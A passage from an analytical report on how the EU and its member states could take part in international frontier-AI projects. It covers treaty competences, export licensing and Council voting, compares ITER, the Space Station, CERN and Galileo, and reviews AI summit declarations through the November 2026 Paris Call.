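The Dutch would have an argument that Sweden lacked, because the treaties expressly preserve member states' own powers in research but not in environmental policy. The Court has not decided how far this protects a government that negotiates alongside the Union. The Court would probably let the Netherlands contribute its own money but object if the Dutch undermined the Union's bargaining position.

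The duty is also slow to enforce. The Court ruled almost five years after Sweden's proposal, and it declared a breach without imposing a fine. A government in a hurry to join an AI project might accept that risk. The agreement would normally still bind it towards the foreign partner, so its obligations to the United States could conflict with its obligations under EU law.

### Promises that would affect common rules

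The ERTA rule bars member states from taking on international obligations that affect common EU rules, even when the Union is not negotiating. France can offer the Emirates a site for a data centre, but it cannot promise that companies using it will be exempt from the AI Act or EU data-protection law. A data embassy could plausibly conflict with the ERTA rule, because a foreign government may want its own law to apply to servers on French soil. France could agree not to search the servers, but it could not exempt the companies running them from EU rules.

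The same limit applies to groups of governments. A German-Canadian alliance could fund joint safety research and publish recommended tests for AI models, but it could not make those tests a condition for selling models in Germany or set its own tariffs or import bans.

### Secrets and security clearances

Governments can withhold the most in the security parts of a joint project. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state refuse to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in arms production and trade, as long as the measures don't distort competition in products that are not specifically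 military.

The exception for information matters more for AI than the exception for arms. The arms exception relies on a list of military products that the Council drew up in 1958 and can change only unanimously, and a general-purpose AI model does not obviously match anything on it. But a government could use the information exception to refuse to tell a Union-led project how its armed forces use AI models or what its intelligence service knows about attempts to steal them.

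The Union has rules for classified documents but depends on governments to help apply them. National authorities vet even the Commission officials who need access to documents marked confidential or above. They also clear companies to handle such documents. When a government gives the Commission a secret, the Commission can't pass it to a foreign partner without that government's consent. If the secret first came from the United States, the government may need American permission to give it to the Commission.

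A Union-only project could hire civilian scientists and protect its own files, but it could not vet its staff without national governments. If one government refused, the project could continue, because other governments could still vet their own citizens. If France and Germany both refused, many of Europe's AI researchers could not do the project's classified work.

### Export licences

National authorities also decide on most licences for exporting dual-use items, which have civilian and military uses. Under the Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, exporters need permission to send listed goods, software or technology out of the Union. Sending software electronically counts as an export. The Union maintains the common list, but the authorities of the country where the exporter is based grant or refuse individual licences, and the Commission can't issue a licence they have refused.

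A government's power to obstruct a project through export licensing depends on where the project is. Most transfers between member states need no licence. A general EU authorisation already covers exports of most listed items to the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan and a few other partners, so a government would need extra measures to obstruct a project there. Exports to the United Arab Emirates more often need an individual licence, which gives the exporter's government more power over a project there.

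A government can control exports of additional items for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for some of ASML's chipmaking machines. Other governments could probably do the same for unpublished model weights, which would give them a say over moving a European company's best model abroad. Such controls would be pointless for the models that Mistral has already published.

The capitals can license dual-use exports because EU law lets them. In two German cases in 1995, about exports to Libya and Iraq, the Court held that restrictions on such exports belong to the common trade policy even when their purpose is security. The Council, by qualified majority, and Parliament could in principle move part of the licensing decision to the Union, although governments have shown little wish to give it up.

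### Votes in the Council

The treaty allows a few exceptions to the unanimity rule in foreign and security policy, but none covers decisions with military or defence implications. A government that dislikes an agreement but doesn't want to stop it can abstain and make a formal declaration. It then doesn't have to apply the decision, though it accepts that the decision commits the Union. If at least a third of the member states, with at least a third of the Union's population, do this, the decision fails.

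Governments can't create a veto by adding a few security clauses to a civilian agreement. The Council tried something similar with the partnership agreement between the Union and Armenia, when it took a separate decision on the foreign policy part under the unanimity rule. The Court annulled the Council's decisions in 2021 because that part was too slight to need separate treatment. The Council could therefore approve an AI research agreement by qualified majority even if it included a chapter on protecting secrets.

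Where a qualified majority is enough, even the largest countries need allies. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the Union's population, but they can't block a decision without a fourth government, because the treaty requires at least four for a blocking minority based on population. Any thirteen governments can also block a decision, however small their countries are, because the remaining fourteen fall short of the required 55% of member states.

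### Has frontier AI become a matter of national security?

Governments that want to keep the Union out of frontier AI could combine these powers to argue that decisions about it should belong to them. They could point out that the most capable models can now find and exploit software flaws, that armed forces want to use these models, and that national security is each government's sole responsibility.

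The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supplies some of the evidence for the first step. It calls frontier AI a "critical strategic asset with an increasingly dual-use potential" and notes its implications for national security. But it concludes that frontier projects need a joint approach at Union level because they require so many resources. It puts the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, of which public budgets could cover only part. A government can accept the Commission's description of the danger and still dispute this conclusion, but then it has to explain how it would pay for a frontier project itself.

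The legal argument fails if it treats every technology with security uses as national security. Even the AI Act's exclusion covers only systems meant exclusively for military or security purposes. If a company sells the same model to a bank and an army, the civilian product remains under the Act. Almost all leading models are of this kind.

The Court has also held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The 2020 case concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to send bulk data about their customers' communications to the intelligence services. Several governments argued that Article 4(2) put the law outside the Court's reach. The Court disagreed because the law imposed duties on private companies, which brought it under the EU's privacy rules for communications. Those rules would not have applied if the intelligence services had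 collected the data themselves without imposing duties on the companies.

The Court also reads Article 346 narrowly. Italy had for years bought helicopters from the manufacturer Agusta without open competition, arguing in part that those used by its civilian services might also have military uses. In 2008 the Court held that a possible military use was not enough. The next year it ruled against Germany, Finland and several other countries that had not paid customs duties on imported military equipment. A government that relies on the exception must show that its security requires it, although the article allows measures the government "considers" necessary.

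These judgments leave a government considerable freedom to act. If the French defence ministry trained a model on its own machines for its own use, the Union would have little basis to intervene. If France ordered Mistral to withhold a commercial model from a Union project, it would have to justify both imposing a duty on a private company and restricting trade. France might succeed if it could show that the model gave its users a serious ability to attack power grids or banks, since the Court counts threats to a country's essential economic structures as matters of national security.

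The Court has not yet decided a case about a frontier AI laboratory. The hardest case would be a laboratory that publishes some research, sells some models and keeps a classified branch for governments. EU law might apply to the research and sales but not to the classified work, even though the same researchers and chips served all three. It is also unclear whether a negotiating mandate for the civilian part would oblige governments to refrain from separate talks on the classified part. Splitting the agreement in two, as the Union did after the Singapore case, would avoid some of these disputes, but separate staff and machines for the classified work would duplicate some of the costs that pooling is meant to save.

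## How did Europe join earlier international projects?

Who signs for Europe has varied from one international project to the next. A single European body joined the fusion reactor ITER on behalf of its member countries. Eleven European governments joined the International Space Station but count as one partner. At CERN, each country is a member in its own right. The European Union owns the Galileo satellite navigation system and has kept China and the United Kingdom out of its secure service.

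### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, meant to show that nuclear fusion can be a practical source of energy. The governments of China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its founding treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, signed for Europe, and no member state did. Euratom is a legal person separate from the Union but has the same member countries and institutions. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) calls Euratom the "Host Party" and France only the "Host State".

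The members contribute mostly components and little cash. Each has a "domestic agency" that orders components from industry and delivers them to the site. Europe's agency is Fusion for Energy, a joint undertaking in Barcelona whose members are Euratom and the member states. The parties to the project agreed the value of each component in advance, so if a component costs more than planned, the member supplying it pays the difference.

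Europe pays about 45% of ITER's construction cost, and each of the other six members pays about 9%. France pays a fifth of Europe's share, or 9.09% of the total, according to Fusion for Energy's *Original Budget 2025* (2025). It therefore pays as much towards construction as the United States or China does, but they each have a seat on ITER's council and France has none of its own. In return for its contribution, France got the site and the jobs and building contracts that came with it.

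The council must be unanimous to set the total budget, change the cost shares, appoint the director-general or admit a member. On most other matters it seeks consensus and, if that fails, holds a vote weighted to reflect contributions. Europe also has a veto over decisions on safety and licensing, because the reactor is on its territory.

Euratom can represent Europe because almost all the money passes through it. Fusion for Energy's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists about €845 million from Euratom, €170 million from France as host and €8.9 million in membership fees, which are less than 1% of the total. The Euratom money comes out of the Union's general budget.

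This arrangement is weak because Euratom made an open-ended promise while the Union's budget has a ceiling. In 2001 planners expected ITER's construction to cost €5.9 billion, of which Europe would pay €2.7 billion, according to Research Professional News (2017). In 2010 the governments raised the cap on Europe's part to €6.6 billion for the years up to 2020. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the Union's spending, warned that the estimate for Europe's contribution had risen by another €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. These figures cover different periods and prices, so the real increase is very large but well below the near-tenfold rise from €2.7 billion to €25.8 billion.

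The worst dispute over ITER's budget concerned 2012 and 2013, when Euratom was about €1.4 billion short. According to EUbusiness, the Commission thought the member states could either pay more directly or raise the ceiling in the Union's budget. Neither option was popular, and it took some eighteen months of argument before the governments and the European Parliament found €1.3 billion in December 2011, mostly by using room left in other parts of the budget. The Commission then proposed to take ITER out of the Union's next seven-year budget so that overruns would not eat into other research. The governments and Parliament kept it in but capped the amount. For 2021 to 2027 the contribution is €5.61 billion, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fusion energy*.

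Europe could not threaten to leave ITER during these disputes because, as the Host Party, it is not allowed to withdraw. Any other party may give notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years, though it still owes its share of construction. Belfield expects the threat to leave to be the allies' main source of influence in an American-led AI project, but a European host that accepted ITER's terms could not make that threat.

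The treaty has no clause for expelling a member either. Russia therefore still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes. The unanimity rule also gives Russia a veto over the total budget.

### What Euratom can do that the Union can't

Six countries founded Euratom in 1957 and gave it unusually strong powers. At the time, they expected nuclear energy to be as important as coal and steel.

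The Euratom treaty lets the Commission negotiate nuclear agreements and conclude them with the approval of a qualified majority in the Council. The European Parliament has no right to refuse consent to these agreements, although it would have that right with a large AI agreement. The ITER treaty entered into force in October 2007, eleven months after it was signed, but work could start sooner because a 2006 decision on EUR-Lex applied the treaty provisionally. The decision also gave the new organisation and its staff privileges, such as tax exemptions, inside the member states.

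Euratom also requires a government that plans a nuclear agreement with another country to show the draft to the Commission. If the Commission objects, the government can't conclude the agreement until it has met the objection or won a ruling from the Court of Justice. A similar rule for AI would have required France to send the Commission its 2025 framework with the United Arab Emirates before signing.

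Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in the member states, while the companies that hold these materials have the right to use them. An equivalent rule for AI would make the Union the owner of every advanced chip in Europe's commercial data centres. No treaty article gives the Union a similar right over chips, and the member states' governments would have to agree unanimously to add one.

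The Union hardly needs Euratom's treaty just to sign an agreement, though. Its ordinary research powers already allow an AI project with one European member, one delivery agency and one main budget.

European countries outside the Union depend on Euratom for their place in ITER. Switzerland lost its place in 2021, when it had no research agreement with the Union. In November 2025 it signed an agreement that provides for its return. Britain left Euratom when it left the Union. It could have kept a role in ITER by associating with Euratom's research programme, but decided in 2023 to spend the money on fusion at home.

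### The Space Station's European Partner

European governments joined the International Space Station as a single party, without the Union taking part. Fifteen governments signed the agreement on 29 January 1998. Eleven were European, including Norway and Switzerland, which do not belong to the Union. The agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), defines these eleven as the "European Partner", "acting collectively as one Partner" alongside the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada.

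The European Space Agency (ESA) acts for the group. It is a treaty organisation with its own members, not an EU body. It registers and owns Europe's hardware on the governments' behalf, and it signed a separate agreement with NASA, the American space agency. That agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), lists what ESA must deliver: a laboratory, later named Columbus, cargo carriers, and vehicles to raise the station back to its orbit. Governments pay by subscribing to ESA programmes, and each decides how much to contribute.

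In *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*, ESA lawyers Ferrazzani and Farand (2014) call the European Partner "a rather loose association of States". The United States had wanted separate agreements with each partner and initially claimed legal authority over the whole station. The other partners insisted on one joint text, and after months of talks each partner kept jurisdiction over the modules it supplied. The United States still got the lead role. The station's management boards seek consensus, but the NASA chair can decide if the partners don't reach it. Ferrazzani and Farand add that NASA can in practice impose technical requirements on the other partners, along with the associated costs.

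According to ESA's *International Space Station legal framework*, Europe has 8.3% of the station's shared resources and 8.3% of the crew's working time, which is about 13 hours a week. Europe also bartered away part of the use of its own laboratory in exchange for transport on the Space Shuttle, keeping only 51%.

The agreement could bind the European group once four of its governments had ratified and the chair of ESA's council had given formal notice. The other governments could join later, as could any ESA member that hadn't signed. Verdragenbank's *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998), an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Norway, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands had all ratified by February 2000, but that the agreement entered into force for Europe only on 28 June 2005. The missing step must have been the chair's notice.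 The chair probably waited for France, one of the largest contributors, which ratified in November 2004.

Ferrazzani and Farand give a later date, early 2007. The Dutch date is more likely to be right, because the same table lists Belgium as bound on the day it ratified in February 2006, which the rules allow only if the agreement was already in force for the group. Either way, Europe spent at least seven years building hardware for the project before the founding agreement bound it. The United States took ten months, because it treated the text as an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's approval.

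Most of the governments promised in a one-page document to apply the agreement as far as their own laws allowed until they ratified it, although some European states couldn't sign even this for constitutional reasons. Slow ratification did little practical damage. The Columbus laboratory reached orbit in February 2008, more than five years after the date in the 1998 memorandum, but the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 contributed much more to the delay than ratification did.

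The financial commitments were equally weak, since each partner promised only its best efforts to obtain funds. France went further and declared at the signing that its share of the common operating costs could not exceed what its national budget procedure allowed. The European governments spent a year discussing whether this counted as a formal reservation, without reaching a conclusion. In May 1999 France subscribed less to ESA's operating programme. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, this affected only ESA and not the partners outside Europe. This is an advantage of putting an organisation between the governments and the foreign partner, as long as the other governments are willing to cover a shortfall.

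A European government can leave the agreement with a year's notice, but its departure doesn't reduce the European Partner's obligations. Britain signed in 1998, and the Dutch table shows no British ratification, but ESA describes Britain as having joined in 2012.

### Italy's separate deal with NASA

Italy belonged to the European Partner but also made its own deal with NASA. Its national space agency agreed to give NASA three reusable cargo modules, each able to carry up to nine tonnes in the Space Shuttle (ESA, *MPLM Flight Model 1*, 1998). In return, Italy got research time on the station, three seats on Shuttle flights and the right to one long astronaut stay every five years, with at least three stays guaranteed (Pignataro, Bertolotto and colleagues, *Italian Space Agency Science on the International Space Station*, 2015).

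Italy's deal with NASA did not conflict with the European one. Italy's astronauts belonged to ESA's astronaut corps, and ESA advertised their flights as its own while acknowledging that they came from Italy's barter, as in its *Third spaceflight for astronaut Paolo Nespoli* (2015). Italy gave NASA something that ESA had not promised, so the deal did not reduce Europe's common contribution.

NASA turned to Italy again in 2001, after the US government cut funding for the station's living quarters. SpaceNews reported that NASA and the Italian space agency had agreed the outline of a deal under which Italy might build them. Italy never did, but the episode shows why a leading partner likes to be able to deal with national agencies. NASA could look for one European government willing to fill a gap without renegotiating with all eleven participating governments.

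### CERN

CERN has no single seat for Europe because nearly all its members are European states and each represents itself. Twelve countries signed its convention in 1953. The convention admits only states, so the Union can't join. As an observer, the Union can attend open meetings of the governing council but can't vote.

CERN's members pay in cash, roughly in proportion to national income, and CERN owns the accelerators. Hoos and Irgens lead a network of European AI laboratories and want a similar body for AI. They attribute CERN's success partly to its treaty, which gives it stable funding that neither the Commission nor any single government controls. They also credit its reliance on public money alone, its concentration in one place, and its council, to which each country sends both a scientist and a political delegate.

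The history partly supports them. CERN has had a dependable income for decades but has struggled to get large increases. In 1968 Britain refused to pay for the next big accelerator, and the remaining governments quarrelled over which country should host it. They approved it only in 1971, after a cheaper design placed it beside the existing laboratory and Britain had rejoined the project. In 2001 CERN discovered that its Large Hadron Collider would cost about 850 million Swiss francs more than planned. The members did not make up the difference, so CERN cut other work, extended the schedule and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank, the Union's lender.

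Membership in CERN is separate from membership in the Union, and Britain's place didn't change when it left the Union. A member can withdraw at the end of a financial year, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983. Countries can also contribute without joining. The United States provided $531 million in equipment and money for the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors in exchange for a role in the experiments, but it has never had a vote.

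An international project can end its cooperation with an outside country more easily than it can remove a member. CERN's council could end its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because Russia was never a member. ITER's other members don't have that option because Russia is a member of ITER.

### Galileo

Of these projects, the Union has the most control over Galileo, though it had less at first. In 2002 ESA and the European Community, the Union's legal predecessor, founded a joint undertaking to develop the system. They split the development cost and planned for private companies to pay two-thirds of the €2.1 billion needed to put the full set of satellites into orbit.

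Outsiders could join the joint undertaking if they paid. In October 2003 the Community and its member states signed a cooperation agreement with China, which promised €200 million. A year later the National Remote Sensing Centre of China, a government body, became a member, giving China a place in an EU body that was building a system with obvious military uses.

The arrangement didn't last. Galileo has an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, for armed forces, police and other official users, and the Europeans never intended to share it with China. At the end of 2006 the Council closed the joint undertaking and passed its work to an EU agency in which China had no seat. The Commission later placed the main contracts with European firms. China concentrated on its own system, BeiDou, and planned to use frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's secure signal. The two sides argued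 about the overlap for years.

Galileo's finances collapsed at almost the same time, in 2007, when the consortium of companies that was supposed to invest refused to carry the commercial risk. That left the Union as the only investor, so it took over the whole cost, raising €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013, partly from unspent farm money. A 2008 regulation therefore made it the owner of everything the programme produced.

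Even then the Union did not always sign alone. In June 2004 the United States had signed an agreement with the Community and all its member states, mainly to keep Galileo's signals from interfering with the military signal of GPS. Although the hardware was European, the governments wanted to sign for themselves because the subject was close to defence. Full ratification took more than seven years, and the agreement entered into force in December 2011.

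The United Kingdom lost its place for a different reason. Under a 2011 EU law, a country outside the Union can use the secure service only after signing separate agreements on protecting classified information and on access. Britain had helped adopt this law as a member, and became subject to the restriction when it decided to leave. British engineers had assembled the navigation equipment for most of the satellites, and the British government put the country's financial contribution at about £1.2 billion. The Commission nevertheless moved a backup security centre from England to Spain and kept British companies out of sensitive contracts. Since the end of 2020, Britain has had no access to the secure service and no role in developing the system, though phones there can still use the open signal. Britain budgeted £92 million to study a system of its own but dropped the plan in 2020.

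### The four arrangements side by side

| | ITER | Space Station | CERN | Galileo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Euratom | Eleven governments as one partner, with ESA as their agency | Each state | The Union, joined by the member states in some agreements |
| Money | EU budget, with a fifth of Europe's construction share from France | National subscriptions to ESA | National contributions based on income | EU budget, after ESA shared the early costs |
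| Assets | The ITER Organization owns the reactor, and members supply parts | ESA owns Europe's modules for the governments | CERN owns the accelerators | The Union owns the satellites and ground stations |
| Votes | Unanimity on the total budget, weighted votes on most other matters | Consensus, with NASA deciding if there is none | One for each state | Member states only |
| Exit | Others after ten years, Europe never | One year's notice, and the European Partner stays bound | At the end of a financial year | Leaving the Union ends access to the secure service unless new agreements restore it |

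Europe is most clearly represented as a single party in ITER and Galileo, and the Union's budget provides most of the European funding for both. Where national governments provide the money, as at CERN and ESA, they keep control of the decisions. The source of funding predicts who represents Europe better than the legal form does, since the Union used a joint undertaking both for ITER, where it provides more than four-fifths of the European funds, and for EuroHPC, where it provides at most half.

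### How far the cases carry over to AI

In all four cases, governments were paying for machines that did not yet exist, so they could set the ownership rules before anyone had anything to lose. An AI project, by contrast, would start with chips and trained models that companies already own and research teams they already employ.

ITER's delivery method would still work for compute. An agency like Fusion for Energy can promise a foreign partner a quantity of magnets, or of computing hours at a gigafactory, and then buy them from private suppliers. But compute would be harder to value. ITER's members could agree years ahead what a magnet was worth because the reactor would need the same magnet whenever it arrived, whereas an hour on a chip from 2026 will be worth much less in 2030. If the treaty set Europe's obligation in hours, Europe could meet it with obsolete machines. If the treaty set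 it in computing operations, the cost of meeting it would depend on how fast chips improve, and the partners might want to renegotiate the shares every year or two.

ITER's terms would be harder to apply to AI models. A member whose industry invents something under an ITER contract must license it to the other members, free of charge and irrevocably, for publicly funded fusion research. Suppliers could accept this because there was no fusion industry to sell to. Mistral already sells access to its models, and a similar licence would give the other members the models themselves. Mistral would ask a high price for that or refuse.

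The Space Station's rules fit existing data centres better. Each partner still owns what it contributes, applies its own law there and gets a fixed share of the whole. France could contribute computing hours from a data centre without handing it over or forcing its owner to. The partners could also barter computing time for access to models, as ESA traded laboratory space for Shuttle flights. Norway, Switzerland and Britain could belong to the European group on equal terms.

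The Space Station agreement's rules on secrets would cause problems for frontier AI, however. Under the agreement, technical data that NASA sends to ESA counts as sent to all the participating European governments and to ESA's contractors, unless NASA specifies otherwise. That was acceptable for drawings of a docking port, but the US government would almost always restrict the weights of a frontier model to specific governments it trusted. Europe would then act as a single partner only in the civilian work, and its countries would take part separately in the rest.

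Europe's slow ratification is also less reassuring because the station's other partners could build without Europe and add its Columbus module when it came. The founding agreement describes the American and Russian modules as the station's foundation, while Europe's and Japan's would "significantly enhance" it. Europe has much less computing power than the United States, so it would probably be in the same position in an AI project, and its partners could put up with a late signature. A partner that depended on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, however, would have good reason to ask for a guarantee like the one Canada gave for its robotic arm. The station agreement calls the arm "essential" and for that reason obliges Canada, if it leaves, to hand over the hardware, drawings and spare parts the Americans need to keep using it.

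Washington would also have good reason to approach the Dutch directly. Italy's side deal was harmless because its cargo modules were in addition to what Europe had promised. But if Washington made a separate agreement with the Netherlands about ASML, Europe's common offer would lose the part the Americans need most.

CERN's experience is mainly relevant to staffing and funding. It could recruit excellent physicists on public salaries because hardly any companies were competing for people to run particle accelerators. An AI laboratory would compete with some of the richest companies in the world for every senior researcher. A steady income like CERN's would also be less useful to an AI laboratory. CERN's budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, renewed for decades, suits a machine that takes fifteen years to build, but frontier training has needed several times more computing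 power every few years. CERN's members have twice been reluctant to pay for a sudden increase.

Private investors were to supply two-thirds of the money to deploy Galileo, the same proportion as in the gigafactory plan. They withdrew when they saw the risk, and the Union got full ownership by paying for everything. The Union could afford a few billion euros, but it could not pay alone for a frontier AI project costing hundreds of billions, so it would have to share control with the other funders.

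Galileo's two levels of access are easier to copy. An AI project could share its safety research with everyone and keep its strongest models for countries that have signed a security agreement. But excluding a former partner would protect less than it does in satellite navigation. The Union can stop a British receiver from working by changing the encryption keys, but researchers who had helped to train a model would still have much of what they needed to build another one.

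## Who has spoken for Europe in AI diplomacy so far?

In AI diplomacy, no one has yet had to choose between the Union and its member states. Since 2023 governments have mostly signed declarations, and the Union has usually signed alongside a few of its members. The two exceptions are the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the Union signed without its member states, and the Paris Call of November 2026, which three member states signed without the Union. Other countries have accepted all these combinations, but hardly any of the texts required signatories to provide money, chips or models.

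### The Union's representatives abroad

The Treaty on European Union divides the job of representing the Union among three offices. The Commission represents it on most subjects, including trade, research and the AI Act. On foreign and security policy, the President of the European Council, who chairs the meetings of the 27 national leaders, deals with other presidents and prime ministers. The High Representative for foreign policy deals with foreign ministers and international organisations. Ursula von der Leyen leads the Commission, António Costa chairs the European Council, and Kaja Kallas became High Representative in December 2024.

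Frontier AI falls on both sides of this division, so the Commission would speak about safety tests for commercial models, and Costa or Kallas about AI in weapons. None of them can decide the Union's position alone, even on a text without legal force. In 2013, without the Council's approval, the Commission signed a non-binding document with Switzerland about Swiss payments to newer member states. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign in 2016, because the Council decides whether such a text serves the Union's interests.

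National leaders also want to take part when the stakes are high. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, and Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) predicted that an argument over who should speak for Europe in the Ukraine peace talks would dominate the meeting. The leaders agreed on a team made up of the EU institutions and five countries, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Costa said Europe must speak with "one clear and united voice", but the team has at least seven participants, and one of them is outside the Union. If leaders came to see frontier AI mainly as a security matter, they might well send a similar team to negotiate about it, though they would still have to decide who signed any agreement.

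### Bletchley and the AI safety institutes

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government listed the European Union among the countries present. The Union and six of its member states signed the Bletchley Declaration: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* counts 29 signatories. The signatories agreed to identify the risks of advanced AI together and to develop policies in response, but each could choose its own. The other 21 member states did not take part, so only the Union could speak for them.

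In Seoul in May 2024, the Union also signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The Union, France, Germany and Italy were four of its eleven signatories. The statement led to an international network of AI safety institutes, which launched in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members included the Union and France, but not Germany or Italy.

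The European Union and France each have a seat in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Union's seat belongs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. France's belongs to INESIA, which coordinates existing French bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. The two seats are not redundant, because the AI Office can legally demand access to a model and the French bodies have closer ties to a national security service. In 2025, both took part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents. The network's members share methods and results, but they don't have to give each other models or computing time.

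Later summits followed the same pattern. France, the European Union and the African Union Commission all signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The European Union is therefore not the only regional body to sign alongside countries. A year later in New Delhi, European Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen was to endorse the leaders' declaration for the Union, according to the Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

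### The G7

Three of the G7's seven countries, France, Germany and Italy, belong to the Union. The presidents of the Commission and the European Council also attend G7 summits, so five of the nine regular participants represent the Union or one of its members. However, the Union can't chair the group.

In October 2023 the G7 leaders endorsed eleven principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, under the Hiroshima process. Companies follow the code voluntarily, and the governments promised little more than to encourage them to do so. Five European seats cause few problems here because the G7 works by consensus and has no budget to divide.

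### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is closer in subject to a pooled project. The United States launched it in December 2025 to organise supply chains for AI chips, minerals and energy among countries it trusts. The Union attended the first summit as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The Netherlands also attended but did not sign at first, as Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported.

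Some member states then joined Pax Silica without waiting for the Union. Sweden signed in March 2026 (Government of Sweden, *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative*, 2026), and Greece and Finland had also joined by June. The Court had ruled against Sweden for breaking with a common European strategy on chemicals, but in this case there was apparently no common strategy yet.

These moves put pressure on the Commission, which urged the governments to join as a bloc. According to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026), France was among the most vocal sceptics and called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe. France and several other governments asked who would run it and whether it could limit the EU's freedom to set export controls and screen investments. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards the United States. The Commission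 consulted the US State Department and assured the governments that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force.

The member states' ambassadors approved the Union's participation in the US initiative Pax Silica on 3 June without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reported that a "senior official" of the Commission travelled to the United States later that month to sign the declaration, with a mandate from the Council. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the signature was "on behalf of the EU".

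Both the Union and some of its member states have signed Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members, including the Union and five member states: Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden. France and Italy are not on the list, although Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* reports that Italy confirmed its participation. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece together as members.

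The US government evidently doesn't mind dealing with both the EU and its member states. It may even prefer to, since the Elcano Royal Institute interprets the US National Security Strategy to mean that a fragmented Europe is easier to manage.

Because the declaration isn't binding, the Union didn't have to follow the treaty procedure, and the European Parliament had no vote. Marco Perugini accepts in Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) that this was legally correct but objects that Pax Silica is becoming an institution. It has people doing the work of a secretariat, a training programme with Stanford University and a proposed $250 million fund for mining critical minerals. Perugini argues that members who pay into the fund and train their workers in the programme will find it hard to leave, whatever the declaration's legal status. This is a fair warning about such arrangements,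 but the fund was still a proposal in July, and $250 million is very little compared with the cost of a frontier AI project.

A second Pax Silica text shows how much freedom member states have when a declaration is non-binding. On 25 June Estonia became an observer and signed a separate declaration on AI, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *the Pax Silica agreement is an opportunity to advance technology* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Estonia must still apply the AI Act in full, and the ERTA rule would have barred it from signing a treaty that required lighter rules.

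### The Paris Call of November 2026

France, which was sceptical about Pax Silica, launched the next important declaration, and this time the Union's name was missing. On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of names, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

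By the next day, the list of signatories included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The wording also differs slightly between versions. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. Neither list includes the European Union, Germany or Italy, though the call was still open to new signatories. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

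The signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promised to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers promised to build in ways to shut down their models. The text sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

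France, Finland and the Netherlands would need the Commission's help to carry out parts of the call. It refers to safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", but for general-purpose models that role belongs to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office also receives the serious incident reports that the AI Act requires from developers of the most capable models. The three governments can share what their own security services learn, but they can't promise to share everything the AI Office knows.

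Mistral, Domyn and Black Forest Labs signed for themselves, as they would have to in a pooled project.

The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) is a separate document from the November call, despite the similar name. It dates from 2 December, the day France announced EFAI, and concerns European technology and competitiveness.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

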